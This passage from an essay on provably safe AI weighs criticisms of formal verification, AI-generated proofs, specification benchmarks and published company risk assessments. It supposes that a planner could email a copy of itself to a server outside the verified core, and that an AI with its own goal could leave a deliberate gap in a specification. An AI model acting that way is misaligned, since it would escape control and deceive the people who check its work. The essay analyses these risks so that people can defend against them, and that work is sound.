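Dickson argues that modelling is hardest for the threats that matter most. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, we would need to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that advocates were asking for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

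A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposals were narrower. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it does so correctly requires no biology. This reply is right, but the narrower guarantee doesn't stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

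The same choice arises in the warehouse, between proving the aisle rule, which needs hardly any world model, and proving that nobody gets hurt, which needs a detailed one. A simpler world model leaves more kinds of harm out of the proof.

Capable AI makes errors in the world model more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly represents stacked pallets as never toppling. A human manager would probably still stop at a sensible height, but a planner that looks for the most efficient plan the model allows may stack them to the ceiling, even without a bad goal.

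Ammann proposes checking, as the system runs, whether observations fit the world model. If the warehouse's cameras show a toppled stack, the system can stop relying on the proof and switch to a simpler backup controller. This is a good safeguard against errors that show up early and do little harm at first, but it helps much less if the first sign of an error is a serious accident.

Dickson also asks how we would know that the machine we are using is the one the proof describes. A customer using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann accepts this is an open problem, and suggests that existing research on confidential computing and supply-chain security may help.

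### When people can't say what they want

A correct proof is also of little use if the specification leaves out something people care about. Advocates can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover a whole goal. The aisle rule is worth proving even if nobody can write down everything the warehouse's staff want. But the more of the goal the specification leaves out, the less the proof has to do with goal stability.

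Some of the difficulty in writing a specification isn't technical. Suppose slower robots would prevent one injury a year but delay 10,000 parcels. The specification has to set the robots' speed, and the owner, the staff and the customers may disagree about it. Ammann treats this as a research problem in its own right, and is interested in how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and bargain when their preferences conflict.

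### Software without faults for ever

Roman Yampolskiy, whose survey of impossibility results argued against any 100% guarantee, goes further than Dickson. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that even if someone could build a safe system, nobody could prove that it was safe. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct a later version of his argument from a podcast interview. In outline, it goes like this:

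1. Controlling a superintelligence permanently would take a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.
2. It would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
3. Formal verification never reaches 100% certainty, especially for systems that modify themselves.
4. Such a system can store parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee about it holds.
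5. If the result is human extinction, there is no second chance.

Koçak and colleagues add a premise that Yampolskiy left unstated, which is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

The comparison with perpetual motion is weak. The laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, but no theorem rules out a program that keeps a given rule through endless updates. The program that adds 1 to its answers at every update provably keeps its rule.

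Some bugs also don't affect safety. In a warehouse with a small fixed core, for example, the planner can have thousands of bugs as long as the core and the hardware and permissions it relies on have no relevant faults.

Yampolskiy's point about time is much stronger. To have a 99% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe, we need a risk of no more than about one in 10,000 each year. Any mistake in a proof is there from the start, so it doesn't add to the risk year after year. But the proof's assumptions can fail at any time. Sensors wear out, builders move a wall, and an attacker may find a way round the core. A lasting guarantee therefore needs people, or other systems, to keep the world matching the world model, and no proof can ensure that they will.

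He is also right that code can move outside the system a guarantee covers. If the planner emails a copy of itself to a rented server, the core still controls the robots but not the copy. Developers can make the core check outgoing messages too, which is easy if the planner sends only numbered commands but much harder if it writes free text to customers and suppliers.

Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof about a real AGI would still hold after the next revision of physics. This seems a minor worry for most safety rules. For example, replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's made no measurable difference to the calculated stopping distance of a warehouse robot. Goertzel also suspects that an AGI whose goal we could prove stable would need an infeasible amount of computation. That is a more serious objection to proofs about an AI's own goals, but not to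 proofs about a core.

### AI makes proofs cheap

The plan in *Provably Safe Systems* relied on AI to make proofs easier to find. At the time, people wrote most proofs about software by hand, as the seL4 team had done. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to this manual work than to any limit of the theory.

In 2026 AI made finding proofs much faster, most visibly in mathematics. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written it in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The proof of the Riemann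 hypothesis in November was 17 million lines of Lean, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later.

Lean checks every step, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines. People only have to check that the final theorem, with its definitions, is the one they wanted. ARIA's call for proposals makes the same point about software: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI."

A warehouse program doesn't come with a settled statement to prove, as a problem in mathematics usually does. For centuries, mathematicians have agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2.

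### From writing proofs to writing specifications

AI agents can now verify a good deal of software when people supply the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark based on 43 real software projects, with 2,705 specifications in Lean. One specification requires a new bank account to have a balance of zero. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications and finished 27 projects. Ten of the other 16 were not finished by any agent, even when it was given the code.

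So proof was still an obstacle for larger programs, at least with the models of mid-2026. The agents mostly failed on properties that depend on many parts of a project at once. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications were typically missing the same few invariants, which the agents never discovered. In a few cases agents succeeded by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but slower, another example of giving up performance to get a proof.

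Smaller verification tasks are easier. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that one freely available 31-billion-parameter model produced verified Dafny code for nearly 91% of its tasks when it received the outline of each routine and could correct its errors. Without this help, the models tested generally failed. The paper estimates that the method costs several thousand times less than hiring human experts.

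The evidence about specifications comes from Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*. They wrote specifications and proofs for 500 real software faults, then asked the model Claude Opus 4.8 to repair them. Repairs counted as successful if they passed tests that the model hadn't seen. The ranges below reflect three different verification tools:

| What the model received | Faults repaired |
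|---|---|
| A description of the fault | 85.0% |
| The description and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The description and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
| The description, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The model was good at meeting a specification, but gained nothing from writing one itself. When Ma and colleagues asked it only to write specifications, about 56% passed their checks. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour.

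One of the 500 faults, in which a program cut off part of a chart, shows how this can happen. The correct specification requires a frame that contains every point and touches a point on each side. Without the second requirement, a program that always draws an enormous frame would pass with a valid proof, even though the chart would be a speck in the middle.

Tests missed many of these problems. The unaided model's repairs passed the tests for 85% of the faults, but a closer search found inputs on which many of them failed, and only 58.2% of the faults had a repair that survived the search. These results call for caution because language models did much of the checking, and the agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the correct repairs. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for hints, but admit that a few revealed slightly too much.

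The difficulty has therefore partly moved from finding proofs to writing specifications. For short routines, AI can often find the proof once someone has written a good specification. Proofs for large projects are still difficult, though at the present rate of progress they probably won't be for long. For a goal inside a large neural network, we have neither a specification nor a practical way to prove that the network meets one.

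Dickson expected something like this in 2024, when he accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with modelling and specification. When proofs are easier to produce, a gate that accepts only updates with a proof will reject fewer good ones, though it will still reject some.

A sound checker rejects any mistaken proof an AI writes, but it doesn't check whether an AI-written specification has gaps. An AI with a goal of its own could leave a gap on purpose, for example by writing the aisle rule so that it doesn't apply during maintenance. People therefore have to check the specification, and Ammann's thesis includes research on tools that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. In the warehouse, such a tool might prompt them to decide whether a robot may enter an aisle occupied by a mechanic who called for it.

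### What companies rely on today

AI companies don't yet base their main safety claims about their strongest models on proofs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on tests, experience with earlier models, and monitoring of how staff use the models. Its conclusions are judgements of likelihood. For example, it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, misalignment gets the most formal treatment of the three threats the report covers.

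METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but they based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

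Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Better tests may not be enough to show that an AI system is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. She adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

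An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited doesn't require stable goals, because it would hold even if the model's goals were bad. But it gets weaker as models become more capable. A proof that no program can leave its part of a computer's memory doesn't, so containing AI agents is one of the more promising targets for ARIA's projects. Such a proof would still depend on the hardware, and it wouldn't stop a contained model from giving people bad advice.
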